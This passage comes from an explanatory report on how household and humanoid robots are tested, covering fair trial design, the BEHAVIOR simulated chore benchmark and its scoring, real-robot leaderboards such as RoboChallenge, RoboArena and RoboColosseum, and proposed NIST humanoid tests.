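Testers can find where a robot fails by scoring each step separately. One policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested served a pancake in only 4 of 23 attempts. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, so a video that stopped after the flip would have shown no failures. But it lifted the pancake off the cooking surface in only 5 attempts.

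### Fairer trials

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down what counts as success before the trials begin. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and knock over the cup while putting it down, two judged the attempt a failure and one a success. They suggest that the task's designer write the rule and that someone else do the scoring.

One recommended way to compare two policies is to alternate between them in one session, so that the lighting and the room stay the same. Testers can match the starting positions by laying a saved photograph over the live camera image. The person who runs the trials shouldn't know which policy is in control. In a shirt-folding test, for example, someone who hopes the new policy will do better may lay the shirt out more helpfully or accept a crooked fold. Researchers should publish the number of trials as well as the success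 rate, and describe how the robot failed.

Arkhangelskiy reports that a later Toyota study followed this approach with 50 to 200 trials per condition. The study used 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones in total. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes its warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

Some smaller studies now use similar methods. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restored each starting layout from photographs and rotated five anonymous policies through it. It dropped five layouts before scoring because they couldn't be reproduced reliably. *Mulligan* (2026) tests policies from a shared set of 50 starting states and compares each pair only on the states where one succeeded and the other failed. Suppose one policy wins nine of ten such states. If the policies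 were equally good, each state would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time (22 in 1,024).

Real trials are slow, but stopping as soon as one policy pulls ahead is misleading, because luck will often put one policy ahead at some point. A sequential test lets researchers check after every trial, but sets stricter limits for stopping early to control the overall risk of a false result. The method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier tests with the same guarantees. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures other than success and failure, such as how much of a task the robot completed.

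Figure's test in 30 homes followed several of these practices. 腾讯科技 reports that the company counted a job as a success only if the robot finished all of it, treated any safety intervention as a failure, and used the same starting conditions for the policies it compared. 爱范儿 describes the evaluation as blind. Figure still chose the tasks and ran the test itself, so an independent repeat would be very useful.

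### A checklist for robot videos

- Does the company state that the robot was autonomous for the whole task, including the hands?
- Is the video uncut, and how many attempts did the team make?
- Is it playing at normal speed? A person moving in the background or water running from a tap can give this away.
- Had the robot, or its training data, included this room and these objects before?
- How much training did the robot have on this particular chore?
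- Did anyone reset the scene, help the robot or stand ready to catch it?
- How long did it work before it had to stop, and did it stop because of heat, the battery or a mistake?
- If there is a success rate, how many trials is it based on, and who decided what counted as a success?

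## What do simulated household benchmarks measure?

A fair test of a household robot takes hundreds of attempts from matching starting positions. With a physical robot, somebody has to reset the room before each attempt, but a simulator can restore the room exactly and run many copies at once. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *BEHAVIOR* that simulated tests are faster, safer and easier for other laboratories to reproduce.

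Simulated benchmarks are also cheap to run. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, tested a policy on 100 simulated chores, ten times each. The 1,000 runs took about 20 hours on eight machines and cost about $300, or 30 cents a run. Falls did not damage any hardware. The researchers also saved the positions of the robot and its surroundings once per simulated second, so they could return to the moment before a mistake and try something else.

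### A survey of unwanted chores

The chores came from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 simulated activities built mainly at Stanford University. Researchers picked the 100 activities in an earlier version from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. For the larger version, Li, Zhang and colleagues (*BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2024) asked people what they would like a robot to do.

The candidate activities came from time-use surveys and the titles of WikiHow how-to articles, and were then cut to 2,090. Through an online marketplace for small jobs, 1,461 people rated the activities from 1 to 10, with 50 ratings per activity. Average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor at the top and playing games near the bottom. The final 1,000 activities are the 909 rated highest plus 91 from the earlier version of the benchmark.

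This is a better basis than researchers' guesses about what people want, but the researchers filtered the list before anyone voted. They removed steaming clothes because the simulator couldn't reproduce the physics, sweetening food because it requires a sense other than sight, and everything that involves other people or live animals. A difficult chore that many people want a robot to do could therefore be missing. The voters were online workers in the United States, and fewer than 6 percent reported a disability, although disabled people may have the most to gain from a household robot.

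### Four conditions out of six

Each activity in BEHAVIOR-1K has a list of conditions that hold at the start and a list that must hold at the end. The conditions are simple statements about objects, such as "the food is cooked" or "the cloth is folded". People without technical training wrote them using a visual version of a formal language. The simulator checks them against properties of each object, such as its position and temperature. A chicken leg, for example, counts as cooked once it has reached 74°C. The conditions don't specify a method, so the robot can work in any order and use either hand.

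The main score is partial credit, which the organisers call the Q-score:

Q = goal conditions met at the end / all goal conditions

If a goal can be met in several ways, the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* scores the robot on the one it came closest to completing. Full success requires meeting every condition.

Suppose a laundry task starts with two dirty shirts and has six goal conditions, since each shirt must end up clean, dry and folded. A robot that washes and dries both shirts but leaves them unfolded in the dryer meets four conditions, so its partial score is 4/6, or 0.67, and its full-success score is 0. If it did the same on every run, it would average a partial score of 0.67 without ever completing the task.

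A robot that never moves would still score 0.33 by this formula, because the dirty shirts were dry to begin with and so two of the six conditions already hold. Designers can prevent this by leaving out conditions that are true from the start. But a partial score is hard to interpret without knowing which conditions are on the list and how much work each one takes.

Partial credit is still useful to researchers. When no robot can finish a chore, every policy has a success rate of zero, but the partial score shows which one got furthest.

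The score also excludes side effects. If the robot smashes a vase on its way to the washing machine, it loses no points unless the vase is part of the goal. At the Beijing Games, by contrast, judges deducted points for collisions and dropped items.

### The 2025 and 2026 challenges

Since 2025, the Stanford group has run an annual competition on some of these activities. The first BEHAVIOR Challenge had 50 tasks and came with 10,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by teleoperating the simulated robot for more than 1,200 hours. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, achieved a partial score of 0.26 and completed the task in 12.4 percent of its runs on hidden test cases. Four of the 18 entries scored zero.

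The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 tasks in seven simulated settings, with 20,000 demonstrations totaling 1,950 hours. The winners were announced in November. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the second-placed team, IF1001, lists the leading results on the hidden tests.

| Team | Year and place | Tasks | Partial score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025, first | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
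| The North Star | 2025, fourth | 50 | 0.120 | 7.6% |
| The North Star | 2026, first | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 2026, second | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 2026, third | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The task sets differ between the two years, but results also improved on the 50 tasks from 2025. IF1001 finished 38.1 percent of its runs on those tasks in its own evaluation, about three times the previous year's best, even though the time limit was a quarter shorter. It used a world action model, which learns to predict future camera images along with the robot's movements. Larchenko's group, which included the 2025 winners, kept the previous year's type of model and trained it for longer, and its partial score on the same tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371.

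Larchenko and colleagues also watched runs of ten tasks from both years and labelled the cause of each failure, splitting a run between causes if there were several. Doing the steps in the wrong order accounted for 13 failures in 2025 and about 7 in 2026. One reason for the improvement is that in 2026 the team cut the endings of recordings that continued after the chore was finished. In 2025, those endings had taught the policy to stop too early.

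Poor dexterity, mostly inaccurate grasping and placing, accounted for about 30 failures in 2025 and 32 in 2026. The team thinks this is partly because robots now get far enough in the tasks to attempt the difficult grasps. Handling objects is the largest remaining problem, as it is for robots that fold real shirts.

### Almost finished chores and lucky runs

He and colleagues publish results for every task. The table combines their three rounds of ten runs for some of the tasks.

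| Task | Partial score | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| Cooking hot dogs | 0.90 | 26 of 30 |
| Collecting children's toys | 0.84 | 11 of 30 |
| Sorting vegetables | 0.71 | 1 of 30 |
| Turning on a radio | 0.67 | 20 of 30 |
| Picking up toys | 0.45 | 0 of 30 |
| Making pizza | 0.00 | 0 of 30 |

The robot scored 0.71 at sorting vegetables, higher than at turning on the radio, but it finished the radio task 20 times as often. The radio task probably has only one condition, so it offers no partial credit. Sorting vegetables has many conditions, and the robot nearly always missed at least one. Someone who has to check the vegetables and move the last few would save some effort, but less than the score suggests.

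With only ten runs per task in each round, luck can change a task's score a lot. On a task called "bringing water", the same system succeeded in 50 percent of its runs in the first round and 90 percent in each of the other two. Results for a single task can therefore mislead, but averages over all 100 tasks are much steadier, at 39.8, 41.6 and 41.4 percent for the three rounds.

Some of this luck comes from the simulator. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* warns that the same policy can get different results from the same starting position, so it tells teams not to assemble a score from their best runs. The organisers repeated the ban in October and hid the public scores during the last week so that teams could not tune their entries to them (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026).

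He and colleagues calculated how much such picking would have raised their success rate. The rate was 40.9 percent in their own evaluation. Taking the best result for each test case from all their past runs, which used various settings, would raise it to 79.5 percent. The higher rate is encouraging for the researchers, but a household would get the result of the first run.

### Known chores in familiar houses

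The hidden test cases differ from the public ones in where the objects and the robot start. They guard against tuning to particular cases, and IF1001 scored almost the same on both, 0.613 on the public cases and 0.615 on the hidden ones. But the chores are the same 100 that teams trained on, with an average of 19.5 hours of demonstrations for each. The challenge therefore measures how well a robot does a chore it has practised when the starting positions change.

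General-purpose capability, as defined earlier, also requires doing new chores in new places. A policy can do well in the challenge even if there is no way to ask it for a new chore. Larchenko's policy doesn't read instructions. It has a learned code for each of the 100 tasks and none for any other task. IF1001's model does read the instruction, but it also receives a task number. The team trained 17 add-on networks for different groups of tasks, partly because 17 of the chores start in the same kitchen and look almost identical at first.

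Larchenko's results include a task in which a familiar scene changed. The partial score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to 0 in 2026. In all 199 demonstrations, the tray of bacon was at about the same height in the fridge, but in seven of the ten 2026 test cases it was on a shelf about 41 centimetres lower. A person would hardly notice the difference. The robot also failed the other three cases, so the lower shelf can't be the whole explanation.

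Training on many chores, however, seems to have produced some flexibility within them. Larchenko's policy was trained without examples of recovering from mistakes, but it sometimes picked up an object it had dropped or switched to the other arm. In one run it put the trash bin down too early, then placed a can straight into it and skipped the usual step of picking up the bin. In the team's earlier work, policies trained on a single task had made no such attempts.

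BEHAVIOR-1K contains 900 activities that the 2026 challenge didn't use. The organisers could easily test flexibility by picking some of these at random, withholding the demonstrations, and giving each robot only a written instruction.

### A language model that practises

One approach to the challenge is closer to learning a new chore on the job. For 14 tasks on which their policy did badly, Larchenko and colleagues gave control of the robot to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Astra wrote short programs that measured positions in the camera images and sent the robot one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper.

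Astra practised each chore before the test. It tried one difficult part at a time and compared its movements with the human recordings. After a failure, it restored the scene and tried again. It then wrote instructions for later copies of itself. Nobody changed the model's internal settings. When the team moved sessions that had practised a chore to new layouts of the same chore, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded.

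On the 14 tasks, Astra's partial score was 0.639 and the learned policy's was 0.108. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the team chose tasks where the policy was weak and Astra had often already done better in trials. Astra showed a similar level of ability in a broader test. According to He and colleagues, a SenseNova team ran Astra once on each of the 100 tasks, and it completed 37 percent of them.

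This is progress towards general-purpose capability, since one model learned very different chores without retraining. But the model relied on being able to undo mistakes, and a robot in a real kitchen can't undo dropping an egg. A typical run also took about 38 minutes, roughly 17 times as long as the simulated events it controlled, and cost tens of dollars.

### Touch, cloth, time and legs

The simulator leaves out or simplifies several things that matter in a home.

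The rules allow a policy to use colour images, depth images and the robot's joint readings, but not touch, so the benchmark can't show whether a robot would do better with a sense of touch. Larchenko's team partly makes up for this with a rule that reopens the gripper if it closes completely when it should be holding something, because that means it has missed.

BEHAVIOR-1K can simulate cloth and check whether it is folded, although simulated fabric only approximates real fabric. The challenge makes little use of these features. Its washing and cleaning tasks involve items such as a baseball cap, boxing gloves and dog toys, so a high score is almost no evidence that a robot could handle a basket of shirts.

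Some changes in simulated cooking follow rules instead of simulated physics. Dough turns into a pie when it reaches a set temperature in the oven, so the test measures whether the robot got the dough into a hot oven, and the pie is always good. This is a sensible shortcut for testing robots, but it makes cooking easier than it is in a real kitchen.

The simulated world pauses while the robot's software computes, so food can't burn or boil over in the meantime. The 2026 rules allow one second of computing for each simulator step, and there are 30 steps in a simulated second. By the organisers' figures, the software gets about 10.85 hours of computing for the longest task, which lasts 39,060 steps, or less than 22 minutes of simulated time.

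This also affects comparisons of speed. IF1001 reports that its robot averaged 211 seconds on 60 tasks it completed, compared with 313 for the people who recorded the demonstrations. Those people worked by remote control, which is slower than using their own hands, and the robot's figure counts only simulated time.

The default robot, the Galaxea R1Pro, has two arms with simple grippers and a base that rolls in any direction. The 2026 rules let teams use other robots that the simulator supports, but walking earns no points, so a robot can win without climbing stairs or balancing on two feet. Even the rolling robot fell in some of Larchenko's runs, usually after running into an object. Like the half-marathon, the challenge doesn't measure whether a humanoid can carry a full basket upstairs.

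### From a simulated flat to a real one

Li and colleagues tested whether simulated scores carry over to a real robot. They scanned a mock apartment, built a virtual copy, and had a two-armed robot on wheels collect empty bottles and cups and put them in a bin. In both apartments, the robot used ready-made skills such as "pick" and "navigate", and a policy or a person decided which skill to use next.

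| Where | Who chose the steps | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Trained policy | 50 | About 40% |
| Real apartment | A person | 27 | About 22% |
| Real apartment | Trained policy | 26 | 0% |

With no successes in 26 runs, the policy's true success rate in the real apartment could still be as high as about 11 percent, far below 40 percent. In the middle row, a person made all the decisions and the robot still succeeded only about half as often as in the simulator, so part of the gap came from carrying out the steps. The rest came from choosing the steps, because the real camera handled bright and dark areas poorly and the wood grain on the tables looked different, which led the policy to pick the wrong action.

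Grasping caused about 40 percent of the real failures and none of the simulated ones. The simulator had made grasping easy by attaching an object rigidly to the gripper as soon as all the fingers touched it. When Li and colleagues switched this help off, success fell from between 42 and 77 percent to zero on all three chores they had tried. The 2026 challenge rules still let teams customise the grasping mode, so some scores may depend on how realistic the grip was.

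The robot and training method in this experiment are several years old, and newer policies may transfer better, but some of the causes remain. Larchenko and colleagues report that Astra could calculate positions from the simulated depth images with a worst error of about a thousandth of a millimetre, far smaller than any real depth camera's. They also found that early practice with a lighter robot base and different cameras did not carry over to the official setup, even though both setups were simulated.

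A simulated score could be a poor estimate of the real success rate and still be useful. If five policies all did half as well in a real kitchen but kept the same ranking, developers could choose the best one in the simulator and test only that one on a robot. If the ranking changed, a team could spend a year improving its simulated score and end up with a worse robot. Li and colleagues tested only one trained policy on the real robot, so their experiment can't show whether the ranking holds. Finding out would take many policies, each tested both in the simulator and in a real room.

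## How are real robots compared on everyday tasks?

Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare because the tests differ. If one laboratory reports that its robot folds a towel 80 percent of the time and another reports 40 percent, the first robot may be better, or it may have had a smaller towel, more time, or a judge who accepted crooked edges. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had an arm on a table fold a dishcloth twice and put it to one side. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a Unitree G1 humanoid 150 seconds to fold a flat towel in half with the edges aligned. In these tests, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model folded the dishcloth in 20 percent of attempts and never folded the towel, and neither figure is its success rate at folding in general.

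Yakefu and colleagues have seen a measured success rate go from 0 to 100 percent, or the reverse, while the robot, the task and the policy nominally stayed the same. To find out why, they had three kinds of people run the same tests. Developers testing their own policies got the best results. Their placement of the objects seemed random, but they kept returning to positions where the policy had already succeeded. People who had only read the instructions got unstable results because they sometimes hit those positions by accident and sometimes missed them. The people who had recorded the training demonstrations tested most fairly, but even they found it hard to repeat the same spread of positions.

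Fixing more of the test conditions makes scores easier to compare but makes the test less like a home. The main benchmarks differ in how many conditions are fixed.

### One set of robots for everyone

RoboChallenge keeps its robots in one place and lets outside teams control them over the internet. Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company, built it with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. It opened with ten robots of four types. All were robot arms, and one type had two arms on a movable platform. Each team runs its policy on its own computers, requests camera images, and sends back movements for the robot to carry out in order.

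The first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as watering a plant, plugging in network cables and hanging up a toothbrush cup. Teams get up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task for training. Before each attempt, a tester matches the objects' positions to a photograph from a demonstration not used for training. Every policy gets ten attempts per task.

Each attempt is worth up to ten points. In the drawer task, the robot earns two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning its gripper to the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for returning the arm to its starting position. It loses half a point for each retry, and the tester ends the attempt after more than four failed retries in a row. A robot that opens the drawer on its third try and then returns its arm scores nine. The attempt counts as a success even if the arm doesn't return.

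Yakefu and colleagues tested two versions of π0.5. For the specialist version, they trained a separate copy of the model on each task. For the generalist version, they trained one copy per type of robot on all of that robot's tasks.

| Task | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Stack three bowls | 100% | 80% |
| Turn on a faucet | 100% | 60% |
| Put a pair of shoes on a rack | 90% | 0% |
| Fold a dishcloth | 20% | 0% |
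| Clear trash and dishes from a table | 10% | 30% |
| Water a potted plant | 0% | 0% |
| Make a vegetable sandwich | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 43% | 18% |

The generalist version is closer to general-purpose capability, although it had been trained on every task. The comparison probably overstates how much performance a policy loses by being general, because the generalist saw only about 50 demonstrations of each task. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) explains that teams can now enter either kind of policy, on separate tracks.

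Averaged over all the policies in the first round, the success rate was 8 percent on tasks with soft materials and 42 percent on picking something up and putting it down. The group with the lowest rate, 5 percent, was tasks in which the robot sees the same picture at different stages, such as pressing three buttons in order. Policies that use only the current image have no record of which buttons the robot has already pressed.

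In November 2026, the Chinese technology site 智东西 reported that the best success rate on Table30 had risen from just over 40 percent to nearly 70 percent in a year, and that the top position had changed several times. With 300 attempts, chance accounts for only about six points either way, so the improvement is too large to be explained by chance. The site didn't specify the track, but the starting figure matches the specialist π0.5's score.

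Because access is remote, the organisers can't see what is running at the other end. A team could use 30 specialist models where the rules call for one generalist, or even have a person steer the robot. Yakefu and colleagues say they rely on users' honesty and encourage them to publish their code. The starting positions are also the same for everyone, so teams could in principle tune their policies to them, although the organisers had not seen this happen when they wrote.

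A high score also depends on the people who train the model, and a family would not have such people to help it. In a contest in Shanghai in November 2026, 15 teams got the same open model, the same type of two-armed robot and 48 hours to prepare the model for three table-top tasks. 智东西 reports that the organisers' 647 demonstrations included no star fruit or green peppers, which were in the test, so teams had to record their own. One team added more than a hundred recordings but didn't beat its first-round score, because the recordings didn't match the task well.

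*RoboDojo* (2026) tests policies on 18 real tasks with three kinds of robot, ten attempts each. For comparison, expert human operators do the same tasks by controlling the same robots. If a policy fails a task that the experts can do, the policy needs work, but if the experts fail too, the hardware or the rules may be the obstacle. The start-up Simate took first place on the RoboDojo leaderboard in September, according to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026).

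### Blind comparisons in ordinary places

*RoboArena* (2025) instead lets the tasks vary. An evaluator at one of seven academic institutions arranges whatever objects are at hand and writes an instruction. The system picks two policies, and the robot runs them one after the other from the same starting arrangement. The evaluator records which did better without knowing which policy is which. The first study had 612 such comparisons.

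The result is a rating for each policy, as in chess. If policies A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a comparison is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A is rated 100 points above B. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. If we ignore ties, A therefore wins about 1 / 1.56, or 64 percent, of the comparisons. With a 400-point gap, A would win about 91 percent.

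The formula depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to every policy would change nothing. A buyer therefore can't learn from a rating how often a robot finishes its job. If A picks up the cup and drops it while B never touches it, A wins, so a policy could rank first by failing less badly than the rest. In June 2026 the Chinese start-up Spirit AI reached first place, ahead of Nvidia (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). This shows that its policy was better than its rivals at the tasks evaluators chose, on the one type of arm that RoboArena uses.

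Nguyen and colleagues kept the blind paired comparisons but also recorded whether each policy finished the task. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, up to 30 full-time operators hired for the study collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, parks, food courts, homes and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. The policies ran on two kinds of single arm and a two-armed robot, and had not been trained for the particular task.

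Their rating allows for difficulty. It gives each policy an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and estimates both from the results, with the help of the evaluators' own ratings of the tasks from 1 to 10:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

They then convert θ to the same kind of scale as chess ratings, but a 100-point lead now means something different. On a hard task where the lower-rated policy succeeds 6 percent of the time, the higher-rated one succeeds about 10 percent. On an easy task, the same lead might raise the success rate from 83 to 90 percent.

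Most of the tasks were hard. The systems succeeded 30.7 percent of the time on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, and 0.4 percent of the time on those rated 9 or 10. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six kinds, such as stacking things, opening and closing things, and handling cloth, and no system succeeded more than 13 percent of the time on any kind.

Three of the eight systems were general-purpose AI models that had seen no demonstrations. They used camera images to choose a new arm position up to 30 times per attempt. In 901 comparisons with specialised robot policies, the general models got further in 394, less far in 265 and equally far in 242. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better than their specialised opponents on average, and Grok 4.7 did worse. This matters for general-purpose capability because an owner can give such a model a new chore without recording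 demonstrations. However, the models still usually fail, so they are not ready for a kitchen. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a test based on jobs such as making milk tea and coffee.

### What a hundred demonstrations change

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second test, this time with five specialised policies trained for each task. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations per task, on the same robot and in the same place as the test, and each policy then made 25 attempts. The best one succeeded in 94 percent of attempts on the two-armed robot, 84 percent on a Franka research arm and 82 percent on a low-cost arm. The tasks included putting a cup in a drawer, taking a bowl out of a microwave and closing a laptop.

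These tasks differ from the ones in the blind comparisons, so the increase from 13 percent to 94 percent isn't an exact measure of the effect of training. Still, it suggests why company demonstrations look so much better than robots' performance in unprepared places. Both results fairly describe robots in 2026, but they measure different things.

Training on the task also changed which policy was best. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five specialised policies in the blind comparisons and first after training. The ranking differed between robots too. Choosing a policy therefore requires knowing which robot it will run on and whether anyone will record demonstrations for it.

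The rankings from blind comparisons also depend on who does the testing. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two random halves, results from the two halves gave the same order for about 85 percent of the pairs of policies on two of the robots, but for only 59 percent on the low-cost arm. Chance alone would give 50 percent. They also found that 400 to 500 comparisons give about the same ranking as 1,000 chosen at random if evaluators are sent the pairs whose order is least certain.

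### The same objects everywhere

A third option is to standardise the objects and let each laboratory use its own robot. The idea is old, and keeping the objects available has been a problem from the start. *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015), which introduced a widely used set of household objects, mentioned an earlier attempt, an online shopping list that was by then full of dead links.

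*ManipulationNet* (2026) sends laboratories kits of physical objects and written rules for each task. The laboratories run the trials themselves and submit them through a common program, and a central team checks them. This makes it harder to report a lucky run than in an ordinary paper, and it lets a team compare a new robot hand with one in another country without shipping either.

A kit leaves out most of what makes a home difficult for a robot, and once a team owns the objects, it can train on them for a year. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) warns that testing repeatedly on the same objects and scenes encourages this kind of overfitting, and adds that ManipulationNet and RoboArena are limited to tabletop tasks. It proposes drawing scenes and tasks at random from a published distribution, so that teams know what kinds of things may come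 up but not which ones. The practical test proposed earlier relies on the same idea, since its list of chores is hidden from the developers.

### Government test methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested robots for years, mostly for dangerous work done by firefighters and bomb squads. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* cover mobility, manipulation, sensors, energy, communications and operator skill. NIST also designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research agency's competition for disaster-response robots. NIST says the competition was the last time anyone rigorously compared the performance of humanoids.

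Buyers of robot hands don't have much to compare either. A review by the National Academies, which advise the US government, found that leading gripper suppliers publish figures for gripping force, closing time, finger strength and repeat accuracy without mentioning any standard or test method. A NIST project is developing measurements of dexterity to fill that gap.

In April 2026, NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* proposed a new test for humanoids. It would combine tasks of four kinds:

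- basic movement and handling of objects
- moving and handling objects at the same time
- working in confined spaces, which requires the robot to keep track of its whole body
- simple understanding of a scene and decisions about it

NIST plans to build a limited number of identical test rigs, give them to US manufacturers and regional test centres, and publish the designs so others can build copies or train robots in a simulated version. The tasks should represent the minimum a buyer could expect from any humanoid on sale, whether for a factory, a home or a hospital. In April, NIST was still asking manufacturers which tasks to include.

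This is the only one of these tests designed from the start for machines with legs and arms. But participation is voluntary, manufacturers may run the tests themselves, and NIST intends to combine the results to show the state of the art, under agreements that protect the companies. If it publishes only combined results, buyers will learn what humanoids in general can do but not which models are better.

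Standards bodies have so far paid most attention to whether humanoids stay upright. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, slides from the standards organisation ASTM, calls stability the number one safety concern. Under the proposal in the slides, ASTM, NIST and the engineering society IEEE would lead work on how to measure stability, and separate safety standards would cover how the robots behave. Prather also argues that standards should classify humanoids by what they can physically do and where people use them, not by how they look. Such a standard would help buyers distinguish robots that can run from robots that can clean.

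### Humanoids that have to walk to the job

Nguyen and colleagues' study of a G1 humanoid in real homes in Malaysia is the closest thing to a controlled test of a legged robot doing housework. Operators wearing a virtual-reality headset recorded 100 demonstrations of each of five chores in those homes. The team trained the same five policies on these demonstrations and allowed 150 seconds per attempt.

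The robot failed all 625 attempts. A single policy that failed all 125 of its attempts probably has a true success rate below about 2.4 percent on these chores.

The evaluators also recorded what share of the listed steps each policy completed. For three of the chores, the first of five steps is "walk forward". The table compares the best policy on each chore with a robot that only walks forward.

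| Chore | Best policy, steps completed | Walking forward only |
|---|---|---|
| Put a T-shirt and trousers into an open washing machine | 44% | 20% |
| Stand a plate in a dish rack | 34% | 20% |
| Carry an empty box one or two metres to a table | 26% | 14% |
| Fold a towel in half | 25% | 20% |
| Hang keys on a hook | 22% | 17% |

Averaged over the five chores, the policies completed between 13 and 23 percent of the steps, and walking forward alone would earn about 18 percent. The humanoid's partial credit is therefore not much better than what a robot could earn with its legs, although on the washing machine the best policies did get further than that. (The other numbers hide some differences, because a policy that sometimes fails to walk can still pick something up on another attempt.)

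After the same number of demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 94 percent of the time on the stationary two-armed robot. The chores weren't the same, so the gap can't all be due to legs, but hanging up keys doesn't look much harder than putting a cup in a drawer and closing it. The humanoid also has to stop in the right place, and its cameras and hands move whenever its body does. This comparison covers only five policies and one small humanoid, and companies such as Figure have shown robots doing longer chores after much more thorough preparation.

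A team led from Hong Kong got far better results with the same model of humanoid. *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's method, EgoHumanoid. Because a humanoid is hard to take to other people's houses to record demonstrations, the team recorded the robot only in the laboratory. People wearing a headset, body trackers and a camera then did the same tasks in other places, which took about 40 seconds per recording instead of 62 with the robot. Software shifted the human camera views to the robot's height and converted the human hand and body movements into commands the robot could follow.

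The four tasks required the robot to walk between one and five metres:

- carry a pillow to a bed and put it in a given place
- push a piece of trash through the hole of a lidded bin
- pick up a toy, turn, walk to another table and put the toy down
- push a cart to a display, put a toy in it and push it away

The team made 20 attempts per setting and scored each one for partial progress. In the laboratory, adding the human recordings raised the average score by 20 points out of 100. In places where the robot itself had never been recorded, adding them raised the score by 51 points, from about 31 to about 82.

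These places were new to the robot, but the training data included human recordings made in them. Shi and colleagues also ran a stricter test in a scene that appeared in neither the robot nor the human recordings. The score was 57.5 with robot data alone and 82.5 when the team added 300 human recordings from three different scenes. The same number of human recordings from fewer scenes gave a smaller gain, so the variety of places mattered as well as the extra data. A company could apply this cheaply, since it needs people with headsets in many homes rather than robots.

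The scores still aren't success rates, because a robot earns some credit for carrying the toy to the right table even if it drops it. Shi and colleagues call the overall success rate unsatisfactory. Putting a pillow on a bed also leaves more room for error than hanging keys on a hook. As with the towel, we therefore can't tell how much of the difference between 0 percent in one G1 study and 82 points in the other comes from the policies. Running EgoHumanoid on the five chores from Malaysia would help to settle this.

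A contest at a robotics conference in Vienna in June tried to make walking or rolling to a job part of a shared test. 紫牛新闻's *IEEE机器人与自动化国际会议旗下智元世界挑战赛收官* (2026) describes a track run by AgiBot and Dexmal, in which contestants' code remotely controlled real robots in a replica supermarket. The robots had to find their own way, take goods off the shelves, carry them and put them down.

### Legs, stairs, time and help

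Few of these tests use legged robots. RoboChallenge, RoboArena and the blind comparisons in RoboColosseum use stationary arms. Legged robots appear in the five chores from Malaysia, in Shi and colleagues' experiments and in NIST's proposal. In the first two, the robots carry light things, such as an empty box, a pillow or a toy, over a few metres of floor. None of the published tasks involves a staircase, so anyone asking whether a humanoid can take the laundry upstairs has to rely on the small stair studies described earlier.

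The tests are also short. The longest limit in RoboColosseum's task list is 150 seconds. Testers also reset the scene between attempts. If an evaluator stops a dangerous attempt, it reasonably counts as a failure, but the tests don't measure how long a robot can work between such stops. Organisers could measure this with the robots they already have by giving a robot a list of consecutive chores, leaving the room as it is between them, and recording each time a person steps in. HolidayFactory already chains jobs like this in simulation.

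The table sets the tests against Fung's three questions about household robots.

| Test | Can it deal with an unfamiliar object? | Does it notice and fix its own mistakes? | How long does it work before someone steps in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge | Hardly tested, since teams train on each task | Yes, each retry costs half a point | Not measured |
| RoboArena | Yes, evaluators choose the objects | Only as part of the evaluator's preference | Not measured |
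| RoboColosseum, blind comparisons | Yes, evaluators choose the objects | Only through success and progress | Not measured |
| RoboColosseum, G1 chores | No, demonstrations come from the test site | Only through success and progress | Not measured, 150-second limit |
| ManipulationNet | No, the kits are standard | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| EgoHumanoid trials | Unfamiliar places more than unfamiliar objects | Only through the progress score | Not measured |
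| NIST humanoid proposal | Tasks not settled in April 2026 | Tasks not settled in April 2026 | Tasks not settled in April 2026 |

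## Does progress in locomotion help with everyday tasks?

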